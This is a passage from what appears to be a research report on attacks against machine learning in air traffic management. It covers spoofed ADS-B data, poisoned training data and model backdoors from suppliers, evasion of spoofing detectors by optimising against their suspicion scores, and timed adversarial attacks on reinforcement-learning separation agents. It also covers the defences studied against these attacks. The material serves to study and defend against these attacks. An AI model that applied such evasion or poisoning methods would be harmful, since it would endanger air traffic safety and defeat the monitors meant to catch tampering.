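A false aircraft position sent in the afternoon would have little effect on a planning tool such as SMART, which made its important forecasts that morning. An attacker would have more effect by altering the schedules, flight plans, weather data or capacity estimates. To do that, the attacker would need access to a network, gained by breaking in or by working for an airline, a weather provider or a data contractor.

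Some of this information also travels in text messages between aircraft and the ground. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that weak authentication and encryption leave these messages open to spoofing. It gives the example of a false cancellation of a flight's clearance, which it describes as a possibility and not as an incident. Many such cancellations would delay departures and make the traffic forecast wrong, even if the attacker did not know the forecasting tool existed.

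The weaknesses in the aviation incidents that operators have reported are mostly ordinary. Biometric Update's account of another GAO audit lists unpatched software, industrial equipment that anyone can reach over the internet, poorly separated networks and default passwords, all of which an attacker can exploit without knowing anything about machine learning.

People would catch some false data without special tools. An airline would probably notice a flight plan that it had not filed, and planners can compare one weather forecast with another. A capacity estimate that is 5% too high is much harder to spot, because genuine estimates often differ by that much. There seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately feeding false data to a traffic forecasting model, but changes that small might leave no visible record.

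### Suppliers, training data and updates

An attacker at a supplier could corrupt a model without touching live data. Someone who prepares training records could mislabel a few, and someone who controls the software build could replace the finished model. Developers can compare training data with radar records, and customers can use an update's digital signature to check that nobody changed it in transit, but the signature doesn't help if the supplier signed an already corrupted model. European information security rules require aviation organisations to consider risks from suppliers, but a backdoor could still pass every accuracy test, for the reason given earlier. No such attack on an air traffic model seems to be publicly known. The failed router installation in Arkansas was an accident, but it showed how far the effects of a single change to shared equipment can spread.

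Many researchers get their data from the OpenSky Network, whose volunteers run ADS-B receivers and pool what they record. Akerman and colleagues trained detectors of false ADS-B data on OpenSky records, as did Ngamboé and colleagues. In principle, a volunteer could submit invented traffic, and a detector trained on it would learn to treat it as normal. This would be harder where many receivers cover the same area, because their records could be compared.

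Navigation interference may already have unintentionally contaminated training data. If more than a quarter of flights over the Baltic region experienced interference in one month, a model trained on that month's ADS-B records probably learned from some false or missing positions. Developers could drop the affected flights, but then the model would not be trained on conditions that controllers there face every day.

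### A detector that examines the radio signal

Researchers have trained neural networks to recognize false ADS-B messages. Ying and colleagues published an early example, SODA, in 2019. SODA uses the traces that small differences between transmitters leave in the radio wave, whatever the message contains.

SODA works in two stages. During the 120 microseconds a message lasts, the receiver repeatedly measures the wave's strength and its phase, meaning how far it has progressed through its cycle. A neural network uses these measurements to classify the message as genuine or malicious. If the message passes, a second network predicts which aircraft's transmitter sent it, and SODA flags the message if the prediction doesn't match the identity claimed in the message. The second network uses only the phase, because the pattern of strong and weak pulses encodes the claimed identity and could skew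 the prediction.

Ying and colleagues recorded 18,675 genuine messages outdoors within half an hour and produced about 45,800 false ones. Some false messages retransmitted the contents of genuine messages, some replayed the recorded radio wave, and the rest described ghost aircraft, which do not exist. They trained on 60% of the data and kept 20% for the final test. The message classifier detected 99.34% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of the genuine ones. A simpler method, the support vector machine, detected only 51.52% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 43.64% of the genuine ones. The network that identifies transmitters picked the correct aircraft out of 238 in 96.66% of cases.

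If every aircraft sends one message a second, a false alarm rate of 0.43% amounts to about 15 false alarms per aircraft per hour, or 1,500 an hour in a busy control centre tracking 100 aircraft. A working system would therefore have to wait for several suspicious messages before alerting anyone.

SODA was also poor at detecting attacks that were missing from its training data, as these detection rates show:

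| Attacks used in training | Resent contents | Replayed radio waves | Ghost aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent contents only | 99.67% | 11.68% | 96.31% |
| Replayed radio waves only | 38.57% | 99.07% | 55.21% |
| Ghost aircraft only | 21.80% | 0.30% | 100.00% |
| All three | 99.36% | 98.34% | 100.00% |

A network trained only on ghost aircraft missed nearly every replayed radio signal. An attacker using a new method might therefore get past SODA even if the method wasn't designed to evade it.

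Another problem is that the experiment's genuine messages came from the open air, while the false ones came through a cable or from inside the chamber. The network may have learned, at least in part, to tell the settings apart, and the published test can't rule that out. SODA also wouldn't help with navigation spoofing, where a genuine transmitter sends a false position.

### Detectors that look for unnatural tracks

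Other detectors examine the reported movements rather than the radio wave, so they can in principle detect a false position sent by a genuine transmitter. VizADS-B, by Akerman and colleagues, turns the traffic around an airport into a series of pictures. Each aircraft appears as an arrow whose size shows its altitude and whose length shows the distance it has just flown. One part of a neural network compresses 15 successive pictures into a short summary, and another part reconstructs the pictures from that summary. Because the network was trained only on genuine traffic, it should reconstruct normal pictures much more accurately than strange ones.

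A program then scores how closely each redrawn sequence resembles the original and marks the sequence as suspicious if the score is below a threshold. Akerman and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of normal sequences would score below it. The program raises an alarm only when more than five sequences in a longer window are suspicious, which removes many false alarms.

The data covered a week of traffic around five European airports, from 100,000 messages for Paris to a million for London. Akerman and colleagues simulated each of five attacks in software about 100 times per airport. VizADS-B detected floods of fake aircraft, single ghosts and false altitudes at most airports, and usually noticed when a real aircraft vanished. It often missed an aircraft whose direction they had reversed, because that changes only a small part of the picture. An expert, who was not directing traffic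 at the same time, looked at the flagged pictures and recognized all the false alarms in about five seconds each. There were fewer than ten suspicious cases an hour.

Later researchers concentrated on gradual attacks and usually report an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of attacks detected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Ngamboé and colleagues list earlier scores for detecting a slow drift in reported speed, which rise from 0.886 to 0.94. Their own detector, from October 2025, reached 0.989. They first trained it to predict the next record in genuine flights, then further trained four copies, one to recognize normal traffic and one each for false altitude, speed and heading. The detector uses the result from the copy that gives the highest probability. The comparison with earlier work is rough because the score depends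 on how fast the false values drift and which flights the researchers chose.

When distinguishing all four classes, the detector had an F1 score of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. It took 7.26 seconds per classification, which Ngamboé and colleagues acknowledge may be too slow when controllers must decide quickly. A version based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, took 2.1 seconds but had an F1 score of 94.3%. They also tested both versions on an attack that was not in the training data, in which an aircraft appears to stop in mid-air. The F1 scores fell to 91.0% and 83.2%. These drops are much smaller than SODA's, but the attack is obvious enough that a fixed rule would catch it.

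About three quarters of the samples in the main test contained an attack, but attacks would be extremely rare in real traffic. If one flight in 10,000 were under attack and the detector kept its 1.2% false alarm rate, it would raise about 120 false alarms for every real one, and a controller would soon learn to ignore it. The F1 score doesn't reflect this problem because precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data.

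### Attacks on the detectors

These detectors are trained models, so an attacker can try to evade them as well. In the formula for evasion, the limit *ε* on the size of each change was only a stand-in for the risk of being caught. With a detector in place, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) \le \tau \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in F$$

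where *s* is the detector's suspicion score, *τ* is the alarm threshold and *F* is the set of tracks that an aircraft could fly and that radar wouldn't contradict. A large change is allowed as long as the detector finds it normal. The reversed aircraft that VizADS-B missed satisfied the condition on *s* by luck. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for such cases.

There is little published evidence of anyone doing this to ADS-B detectors. *SATversary* (2025), a paper about attacks on systems that recognize satellite transmitters, describes an earlier method for adversarial jamming and spoofing that worked against a neural network that classifies ADS-B signals. It also describes a study in which an attacker's transmitter learned by trial and error to pass as an authorized one, using only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs. A control centre would not normally give an outsider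 access to those outputs.

Experiments like these may make attacks look easier than they are. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of methods for recognizing devices by their signals, concludes that the attacks in existing work are "largely unrealistic". A carefully shaped radio wave must still fool the classifier after reflections, noise and the receiver have distorted it. An attack on a track detector avoids that difficulty, because the false values are ordinary numbers in a message and arrive exactly as the attacker sent them. Track detectors may therefore be easier to attack, although the ADS-B attack that *SATversary* describes was on a signal classifier.

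The survey also lists defences, including adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data. SODA's results suggest that this will work best against attacks similar to those examples. Checking ADS-B messages against radar doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker who adjusts *δ* until *s* is low still can't create a matching radar echo by changing the message.

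### Why attack a model if spoofing is enough?

An attacker who only wants disruption and can put a ghost aircraft on a controller's screen may have no reason to study the software behind it. The delays in Dallas and the broken-off landings in Washington support this view, since they happened without any known attack on a machine learning model. False positions also mislead conflict detection software that uses fixed rules instead of machine learning.

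The objection is weaker when the attacker wants to stay hidden. Checks against radar and flight plans will expose many crude falsehoods, but an attacker can evade these checks if the model reacts strongly to particular combinations of small changes. As the sector example showed, such an attack requires control of many inputs. A transmitter near an airport controls a few aircraft positions at most, so the attack is mainly available to someone with access to the data feeds, who could change winds, delays and aircraft counts together.

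Poisoning a model's training data can have longer-lasting effects than spoofing. When a spoofer stops transmitting, the false aircraft disappear and navigation receivers eventually recover. But a model trained on false records keeps its error until somebody retrains or replaces it, and a backdoor can stay inactive for months before an attacker triggers it.

A learned component can also spread an error more widely, because every centre that uses the same model has the same weakness, whereas a radio attack is limited by the transmitter's range. This is only partly due to machine learning, since a false value in a shared conventional database would spread just as far.

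An attacker still needs a transmitter, a way into the network or a position at a supplier to feed false data to a system that uses machine learning. A trained model can even reduce the damage from a single false value if each input has only a small influence on the result, as in the sector example.

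## What happens if traffic forecasts are wrong or manipulated?

A wrong traffic forecast affects flights indirectly, by leading planners to make worse decisions, such as delaying flights that would have fitted into a sector or sending extra flights into one that is nearly full. Controllers still have to separate whatever traffic arrives, and the main safety argument for planning tools such as SMART is that controllers will manage this. Whether they can depends on how large the forecast errors are and how many sectors they affect.

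### How a forecast becomes a delay

Planning software predicts each flight's path, including when the flight will cross each sector boundary, and then counts the flights expected in each sector. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how the FAA's Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS) predicted the number of aircraft in a sector for every minute and used the highest count in each 15-minute interval to represent the whole interval. TFMS declared an alert if that count exceeded a threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter.

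The threshold represents controllers' workload. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a workload model supplies the baseline value, and local staff adjust it for storms, turbulence or broken navigation aids. The recommended time to look ahead is 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After an alert, traffic managers analyse the period and recommend a response, such as delaying departures or rerouting some flights.

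A machine learning model in this chain can predict the path of each flight, with conventional software then counting the flights, or it can predict the count directly. An error in a predicted path affects the count only if it puts the flight in the wrong sector or the wrong time interval, which happens easily before take-off. *Computational Methods for Probabilistic Inference of Sector Congestion in Air Traffic Management* (2013) cites a measured difference of nine minutes in prediction error between planned flights and flights already under way. If flights enter a sector at an even rate, a nine-minute shift puts 60% of them in a different 15-minute interval.

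Sector capacity is also an estimate, and if it is too high, a sector could be overloaded even when the traffic forecast is perfect. Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) found in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* that the FAA's model at the time, which counted only the work of handing aircraft from one sector to the next, overestimated the capacity of both small and large sectors.

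### A sector with room for 40 flights an hour

In an example with invented numbers, a sector can take 40 flights an hour and 38 are due to arrive. The example counts flights per hour instead of flights in the busiest minute to keep the arithmetic simple. Planners are looking for somewhere to send other flights because of storms nearby.

| Forecast | What planners see | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
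| 38 (correct) | Room for 2 more | Accept 2 diverted flights | 40 flights, at capacity |
| 42 (10% too high) | 2 flights too many | Delay 2 flights | 36 flights and two needless delays |
| 34 (10% too low) | Room for 6 more | Accept 6 diverted flights | 44 flights, 4 above capacity |

The high forecast costs money. If each of the two flights waits 20 minutes, airlines lose 40 minutes in total. Two of the diverted flights also didn't need to divert, because there was room for them.

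The low forecast increases the controller's workload by more than the hourly total indicates. If each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector, 38 flights an hour means about eight aircraft at a time. If six diverted flights arrive within the same 12 minutes, that rises to about 14. A count of aircraft in the busiest minute is therefore more useful than an hourly average.

An underestimate is harmless if nobody acts on it, because 38 flights fit. It becomes a problem when planners add flights to use the apparent spare capacity, or when true demand is already too high. With 44 flights on the way, a forecast that is 10% too low shows just under 40, and no alert appears. The FAA's procedure also makes underestimates harder to study because its log and follow-up analysis start from an alert, so they provide evidence about false alarms but not about overloads that the software missed.

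A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose 50 flights might enter the sector in that hour, each with a 76% chance of doing so. The expected number is 38, but if the flights vary independently, there is still about a 20% chance that more than 40 will come. In an earlier paper, Gilbo and Smith criticized TFMS for ignoring this uncertainty and noted that its forecasts seemed less accurate and less stable for sectors than for airports. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025) proposes attaching a confidence interval to each prediction so users can decide how much to rely on it.

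### The errors of a forecast in live use

A 10% forecast error is realistic. AeroSense is a neural network that predicts how many aircraft will be in the airspace around a large airport during the next 15 minutes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* that it already runs on live data as an additional monitor, and that staff are meant to check its forecasts against radar displays and flight plans. In tests on recorded traffic, its errors added up to 10.9% of the traffic in the low-altitude approach area and 4.3% in the busier airspace around it, with average errors of 1.3 and 1.4 aircraft respectively.

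These small average errors still led to many wrong warnings and missed busy periods. On 4 June 2026, AeroSense made a forecast every minute, and Wang and colleagues counted a warning whenever the forecast exceeded a threshold based on the previous week's busiest periods. In the approach area, where the threshold was 19 aircraft, 88% of the warnings were right, but the model missed 35% of the busy periods. In the busier airspace, where the threshold was 50, 71% of the warnings were right and the model missed 21% of the busy periods. Traffic is often close to the threshold when a warning matters, so an error of one or two aircraft is enough to cause a false warning or a missed one.

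Wang and colleagues also tested the model on deliberately altered inputs. In one test they removed 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the aircraft at random. In another they added random noise, up to a fifth of a value's normal variation, to eight of the 18 values that describe each aircraft. Errors grew with each increase in missing aircraft or noise, though the paper shows this only as curves. Removing aircraft inside the controlled airspace raised errors more than removing aircraft outside it.

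These disturbances were random, and a deliberate change of the same size can have a far larger effect, as the linear sector model showed. AeroSense may be especially sensitive to ghost aircraft because it adds up a learned description of every aircraft present, so each additional false aircraft could push the forecast higher. An attacker would first have to get the ghosts past the airport's radar. The addition is important for AeroSense's accuracy, though. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an average, the error in the busier airspace rose from 1.4 to 3.9 aircraft.

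### Attacks on trajectory predictors

Researchers have attacked models that predict the paths of individual aircraft. In *Novel Trajectory Prediction and Flight Dynamics Modelling and Control*, Hashemi (2022) trained six such models, including logistic regression and several kinds of neural network, on public TFMS records of 1,676 flights. Each model used an aircraft's latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and time to predict its next position and time. Hashemi then searched for small changes to the inputs that would change the prediction by more than a chosen amount.

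The attack succeeded on every record and every model. Average changes ranged from 0.010 to 0.024 in the input and from 59 to 207 in the output. Many altered inputs also misled models other than the one they were made for. For example, about 81% of those made for a support vector model misled the logistic regression model.

The practical severity of these errors is hard to judge because the output combines latitude, longitude, altitude and time, and the thesis gives the change as a number without units. If most of it were altitude in feet, a change of 100 would be a tenth of the usual vertical separation. If it were degrees of latitude, the same change would be greater than the distance from the equator to a pole. The 100% success rate therefore shows that the models are easy to disturb, but not that the disturbance would matter to a planner.

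Later work has tried to make such attacks harder to notice. In *Dynamic Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum Iterative Attack With Small Perturbation for 4D-Flight Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) misled four predictors that rely on ADS-B data, using changes that were smooth and confined to few points. The resulting false track should look more like real flight than one with random jumps.

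The evidence on defences is mixed. Hashemi reports excellent performance against the attacks after adversarial training. In *The attack and defense on aircraft trajectory prediction algorithms*, Van Iersel, Murrieta-Mendoza and colleagues (2022) tested three models that predict an aircraft's heading and concluded, more cautiously, that adversarial training may help against weaker attacks. The most robust of the three was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Hashemi co-wrote this paper too, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

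None of these experiments measured how the error would affect a flow decision. To raise the forecast in the example from 38 to 42, an attacker would have to make it count four flights that will not enter the sector. A position error of a mile or two would rarely add a flight to the count unless the flight was close to a sector boundary. There seems to be no published attack on an operational flow tool such as SMART or TFMS, or any published experiment that poisoned the training data of a traffic forecast.

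### Weather, drift and missing data

Ordinary changes can make a forecast wrong. AeroSense has no weather input, so it can react to a storm only once aircraft start to turn or slow down. A tool like SMART does use weather data, but the worst storms are rare, so a model trained on past traffic has few examples of them.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. For example, a new runway may let the same number of flights land with less delay, which makes a model trained on earlier data out of date. If an airline adds flights on a familiar route, traffic grows, but the relationship between traffic and delay may stay the same. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) compares ways of handling drift in models that predict delays, and finds that both frequent and infrequent drift reduce performance. It also warns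 against judging the models by accuracy alone. If 80% of flights are on time, a model that predicts "on time" for every flight is 80% accurate but never predicts a delay.

The results for AeroSense are more encouraging. Its developers trained it on data from March to October 2025 and used it in June 2026 without retraining. Its average errors were about the same as in the original test, but this comparison covered only one day at one airport. When they trained it on four months of data and tested it on a fifth, rotating the test month, the average error in the busier airspace was 1.73 aircraft instead of 1.45. Some of that increase probably came from having less training data.

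Missing data could be a bigger problem, because AeroSense's dataset contained so little of it. Only 0.04% of the aircraft observations were missing, and no gap lasted longer than 12 seconds. The software filled each gap with the aircraft's last known state. That works for a few seconds, but the last known position would be useless after half an hour of navigation interference. *Review of ADS-B Data Usage with the Focus on Data Cleaning* describes a comparison in which sudden spikes in the data had the least effect on reconstructed flight paths, while the harm from slow drift, random noise and missing data depended on the dataset.

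Planners can also prepare for the forecast to be wrong. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) predicts the capacity of 30 large US airports as a range of possible values with probabilities, and then chooses ground delays that would still work if those probabilities were somewhat off. In outline, the problem is

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat{P})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[C(x,\xi)\right]$$

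where *x* is the plan of delays, *P̂* the predicted probabilities, *ξ* the capacity that turns out to be available and *C* the cost. The plan has to minimize the expected cost under the worst probabilities *Q* that lie within a distance *ρ* of the prediction. The distance *W* measures how much probability has to move, and how far. Moving half of the probability by four flights an hour gives a distance of two.

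This has the same form as the training formula of Mądry and colleagues, but the limit applies to the error in the forecast, whatever its cause. The plan would therefore also cover an attack that shifted the forecast by less than *ρ*. The researchers tested the plan only with reduced airport capacities that imitated bad forecasts. A larger *ρ* gives more protection, but it can keep flights on the ground unnecessarily when the forecast is right.

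### Forecasts that change the traffic

When planners act on a forecast, they can distort the data used for later forecasts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 44 flights will enter the example sector. Planners move six of them, and 38 arrive. If the developers retrain the model on the number that arrived, it will forecast 38 the next time conditions are similar. Planners will then move no flights, and 44 will arrive.

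Planners' changes can also distort an evaluation, because a correct forecast looks like a false alarm if developers compare it only with the final count. Developers can avoid both problems by recording the original demand and every change planners made, then training and testing the model on the traffic that would have come without those changes. That traffic is partly a guess, because some flights would have been late or cancelled anyway. An attacker who repeatedly caused false alarms could also corrupt the training data indirectly, because planners would move real flights in response.

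### Can controllers absorb the error?

The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for separation, so a bad forecast is unlikely to lead directly to a collision. A controller works from the current positions of aircraft and can see that 14 have arrived instead of eight. The controller can slow some of them down, put them in holding patterns or ask a neighbouring sector to keep its traffic for longer. The FAA defines the alert threshold as the point where a sector's efficiency may suffer, so exceeding it doesn't necessarily make the sector unsafe.

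A failure in Europe on 3 April 2018 fits this argument. Eurocontrol's flow management system, which compares demand with capacity across the continent's sectors, stopped working. Around half of the 29,500 flights expected that day faced possible delays, but Eurocontrol said there was no safety risk, according to DW's *Thousands of flights delayed in Eurocontrol glitch* (2018). Contingency plans reduced the network's capacity by 10%, as RNZ's *Half of European flights delayed due to system failure* (2018) reports. The system failed because a software test was incorrectly linked to the live system, which deleted all current flight plans. Eurocontrol was confident that no outsider had interfered, according to Airport Technology.

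In that failure, planners knew that the flight plans were gone, so they could switch to a fallback and let fewer aircraft into the air. A forecast that is 10% too low, by contrast, looks normal, so nobody reduces the traffic. Controllers may be the first to notice, when the aircraft are already flying and can no longer wait at the gate.

The argument also assumes that the forecast does not affect the controller's ability to separate aircraft. Sectors have capacity limits because a controller can safely separate only so many aircraft at once. A forecast error that overloads a sector therefore weakens this next layer of protection when it is needed most. If managers also use the forecast to decide how many controllers to schedule, or whether one team can handle two sectors, the same error leaves fewer controllers to handle more aircraft.

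Shared errors make this worse, because an overloaded controller needs neighbouring sectors with spare capacity. Suppose each of three adjacent sectors has a 5% chance of a serious underestimate in a given hour. If the errors are independent, all three will be overloaded together in 0.0125% of hours, or about once a year of continuous operation. If the errors always have the same cause, this will happen in 5% of hours, 400 times as often. Real errors lie in between. SMART now covers all 22 en route centres, so a wrong weather feed or a flaw in a shared model could affect many sectors at once, including those that would otherwise take the extra traffic.

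The forecasts of demand and capacity that planners compare may also rely on the same data. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* describes one data system that supplies models for sector congestion, airport capacity and reroutes. In such a design, a fault in the data could hide an overloaded sector, overstate capacity at the destination airport and cause the system to recommend a route through the overloaded sector. A second forecast would help only if it used different data. For example, a simple count of filed flight plans could check a model that relies on ADS-B. Planners would also need to decide in advance how large a disagreement between the forecasts should make them stop sending more flights.

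## How do AI agents that separate aircraft behave under attack?

An AI agent that separates aircraft chooses turns, climbs or speed changes itself, so false data can lead directly to a wrong instruction. So far, researchers have studied these agents in simulation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) notes that no operational system automates a controller's decisions.

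### How an agent learns to resolve conflicts

Many researchers use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent to fly one aircraft to a target across a two-dimensional airspace, where the other aircraft followed fixed routes at constant speed.

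At each time step the agent receives 20 numbers. Eight give the target's location and the agent's own position, velocity, speed and heading, and the other twelve give the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft. The agent then picks one of nine actions, each combining a speed choice (faster, slower or the same) with a heading choice (left, right or straight on). It can't change altitude, although some newer methods, such as the one in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), work in three dimensions.

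The simulator moves every aircraft and returns a reward. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a near mid-air collision, −0.5 for a conflict, and −0.0001 for any other step. "Conflict" here means an actual loss of separation, which is narrower than ICAO's definition.

From these rewards the agent learns a value, *Q*, for each action:

$$Q(x,u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

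This is the total reward the agent can expect if it observes *x*, takes action *u* and then acts as well as it can. The reward after *t* steps is *r*<sub>t</sub>, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The values start as guesses. After each step, the training program compares the value of the chosen action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Over 20,000 simulated flights, the penalty for a collision gradually lowers the values of the actions that led to it.

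The reward also determines how much risk the agent accepts. Fifty extra steps reduce it by 0.005, and a conflict reduces it by 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the agent would take a route that is 50 steps shorter even if it raised the chance of a conflict by almost one percentage point. A controller would not accept that risk to save time, but the agent's willingness to do so is hard to see in a single value that combines safety and speed.

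### Separate values for safety and speed

Wang and colleagues' agent, SafeDQN, has two networks that receive the same observation. A goal network learns from the target reward and the penalty for each step, and a safety network learns from collisions and conflicts. The agent discards any of its nine actions whose safety value is below their average, then takes the remaining action with the highest total value. Using the average ensures that at least one action remains, but that action may be unsafe because all nine may be dangerous.

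People can inspect the goal network's value and the safety network's value separately. In one situation, when the agent was close to another aircraft, the goal network favoured accelerating to the left, the safety network favoured turning right, and the agent accelerated straight ahead.

Wang and colleagues compared four agents on 500 simulated flights with five routes and 500 with ten. The agents marked "X" observed only the nearest aircraft and trained with varying numbers of routes.

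| Agent | Collisions, 5 routes | Collisions, 10 routes | Conflict rate, 10 routes | Average steps, 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (one combined value) | 5.2% | 15.0% | 5.52% | 203 |
| SafeDQN (separate values) | 3.0% | 11.8% | 1.71% | 325 |
| DQN-X | 7.0% | 11.8% | 3.69% | 217 |
| SafeDQN-X | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.02% | 316 |

The conflict rates are lower than the collision rates, so they are probably per time step rather than per flight. SafeDQN-X was the safest agent, though its flights took almost 50% longer than those of DQN-X. Its advantage in avoiding conflicts shrank when there were more than 20 routes. Even with ten routes and no attack, it had a near mid-air collision in one flight out of 50.

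### Attacking at the right moment

The attack experiments used ten routes. The attacker alters the agent's observation but not the aircraft's real positions, using the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes each input by up to *ε* and requires the network's weights. Because SafeDQN has separate networks for safety and efficiency, the attacker can target either one.

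Most tests used an *ε* of 0.03 on the simulation's own scale, which Wang and colleagues don't convert into miles or knots. They published the effects as curves. Attacks on the goal network made flights longer, and more of them failed to reach the target within 1,000 steps. These attacks also caused more conflicts and collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra time in the air. Attacks on the safety network caused more conflicts and collisions too, but barely changed flight length, so an operator who monitored only delays would miss them.

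An attacker who wants to avoid detection has reason to alter as few observations as possible. Attacks at random moments were inefficient, and had to cover about half of all steps before flights became noticeably longer. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted an existing method that waits until the choice of action matters. It converts the values into shares that add up to 1, and subtracts the smallest share from the largest:

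$$p(x)=\max_{u}\pi(u)-\min_{u}\pi(u),\qquad \pi(u)=\frac{e^{Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{k}e^{Q(x,k)}}$$

If all nine actions have the same value, *p* is zero and the choice between them makes no difference. If one action is worth 1 and the other eight are worth 0, *p* is about 0.16. The attacker attacks only when *p* is above a chosen threshold.

With this timing, attacking 25% of the steps raised the collision rate as much as attacking all of them. For the conflict rate, the average flight length and the share of unfinished flights, 10% was enough. This is a problem for detectors like VizADS-B, which wait for several suspicious sequences to reduce false alarms.

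### Why the best agent was the easiest to attack

When Wang and colleagues used timed attacks on all four agents, only SafeDQN-X performed much worse as the attacks became more frequent. They attribute this to the way the attacker uses each agent's own value estimates to decide when to strike. SafeDQN-X's estimates are accurate enough to show when a wrong action is dangerous, but a poor agent's estimates lead the attacker to strike at the wrong moments, which wastes the attacks.

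The comparison was not quite even. The attacks on SafeDQN and SafeDQN-X targeted safety, while the other two agents have only a combined value to attack. The weaker agents were also already making many of the mistakes that an attack is meant to cause. The experiment still shows that an agent's record in normal traffic is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack, but it doesn't prove that better agents are always more vulnerable.

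Wang and colleagues recommend that a controller's AI be explainable, but that its structure be hidden from outsiders when it is in use. This would hinder a timed attack, which needs the agent's values, unless the attacker could work out the timing from a substitute agent.

### Training drones to cope with false positions

The remaining attack experiments concern drones, which depend heavily on satellite navigation. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) simulates a drone that must reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. The drone uses satellite navigation to find its own position, then calculates where the destination and obstacles are relative to it. If its position is wrong by ten metres, the destination and every obstacle appear to shift by ten metres together, so a single false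 signal corrupts most of the drone's observation.

The defence trains the agent in stages, starting with one that has learned to fly while a simulated opponent interferes with its steering. Each stage then alters the agent's observations more strongly and adjusts its value network so that the network's prediction errors stay similar from one stage to the next. This is meant to stop the agent from forgetting what it learned earlier. The training attacks use the network's weights, but the final tests use simulated satellite spoofing, which requires no knowledge of the network.

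Under a constant false offset, the agent reached its destination within 500 steps in 99 to 100% of flights. The best competing agent with robust training did so in 20 to 24%. An agent without robust training did better than several that had it, so protection against one kind of disturbance can fail against another, much as SODA failed to recognize unfamiliar spoofing attacks.

Panda and colleagues warn against reading the success rate as a safety measure, since reaching the destination is not the same as avoiding collisions. The test may also have been easier than it looks. They chose which training stage to use partly by counting conflicts under a constant spoofing offset, so the attack was not completely new to the design. They also leave tests with independently trained copies of the agent to future work, so it is hard to rule out a lucky training run.

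A subtler attack makes the drone appear farther from an obstacle than it is. Most agents still arrived, but the new one's median number of steps was up to 22% lower than that of the best robust rival. It also had the smallest gap between apparent and true distance from obstacles. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent perceived the risk more accurately. But the agent has no second source for its position, and the simulated attacker acts only near obstacles, so the gap may have been small because this drone stayed farther away from them.

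Another defence keeps several trained policies and switches between them during the flight. In simulations published in 2025, drone researchers used four policies trained against increasing interference with the steering and a fifth, ordinary policy. A selection program estimated how much an attack shifted each policy's values and favoured the policy with the smallest shift. It gave recent evidence more weight to respond as the attack changed. The attacker either knew the network and altered its observations, or spoofed the drone's position to draw it off its route.

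The comparison included an ordinary agent, two kinds of robust agent and one trained on attacked observations. Switching improved average reward by 50%. It produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than the agent trained on attacked observations, and about 10% more than one of the robust agents. With 100 test flights, the 5% difference is at most about five flights, which could easily be chance. The number of conflicts also varied less between flights for the agent trained on attacked observations.

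Both defences protect a single drone. When many drones share their GPS positions, one disturbance can corrupt a drone's own position and its neighbours' at the same time. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) treats this as a game in which the attacker chooses the most harmful position errors within a limit and the drones learn to respond. It gives an approximate formula for those errors, so the training program doesn't have to search for them. Halving the size of the position errors cuts the formula's inaccuracy to about a quarter.

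### Controller agents in 2026

Better tests of controller agents are starting to appear, but they don't yet include attacks. In Project Bluebird, Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS and had its instructors grade two agents. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes with an optimization program. Neither uses reinforcement learning. Each controlled three 30-minute exercises in January 2025, and the instructors rated both unsatisfactory in most areas, including safety. After revisions, Hawk took the exercises again in August and passed in planning, coordination and controlling technique, but not in safety.

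Hawk failed on safety even though it kept the aircraft separated throughout. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six cases in which Hawk had not *ensured* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe if the wind changes, a pilot reacts late or the controller says nothing more. But the reward that Wang and colleagues used gives an aircraft that just misses a conflict the same score as one with plenty of room.

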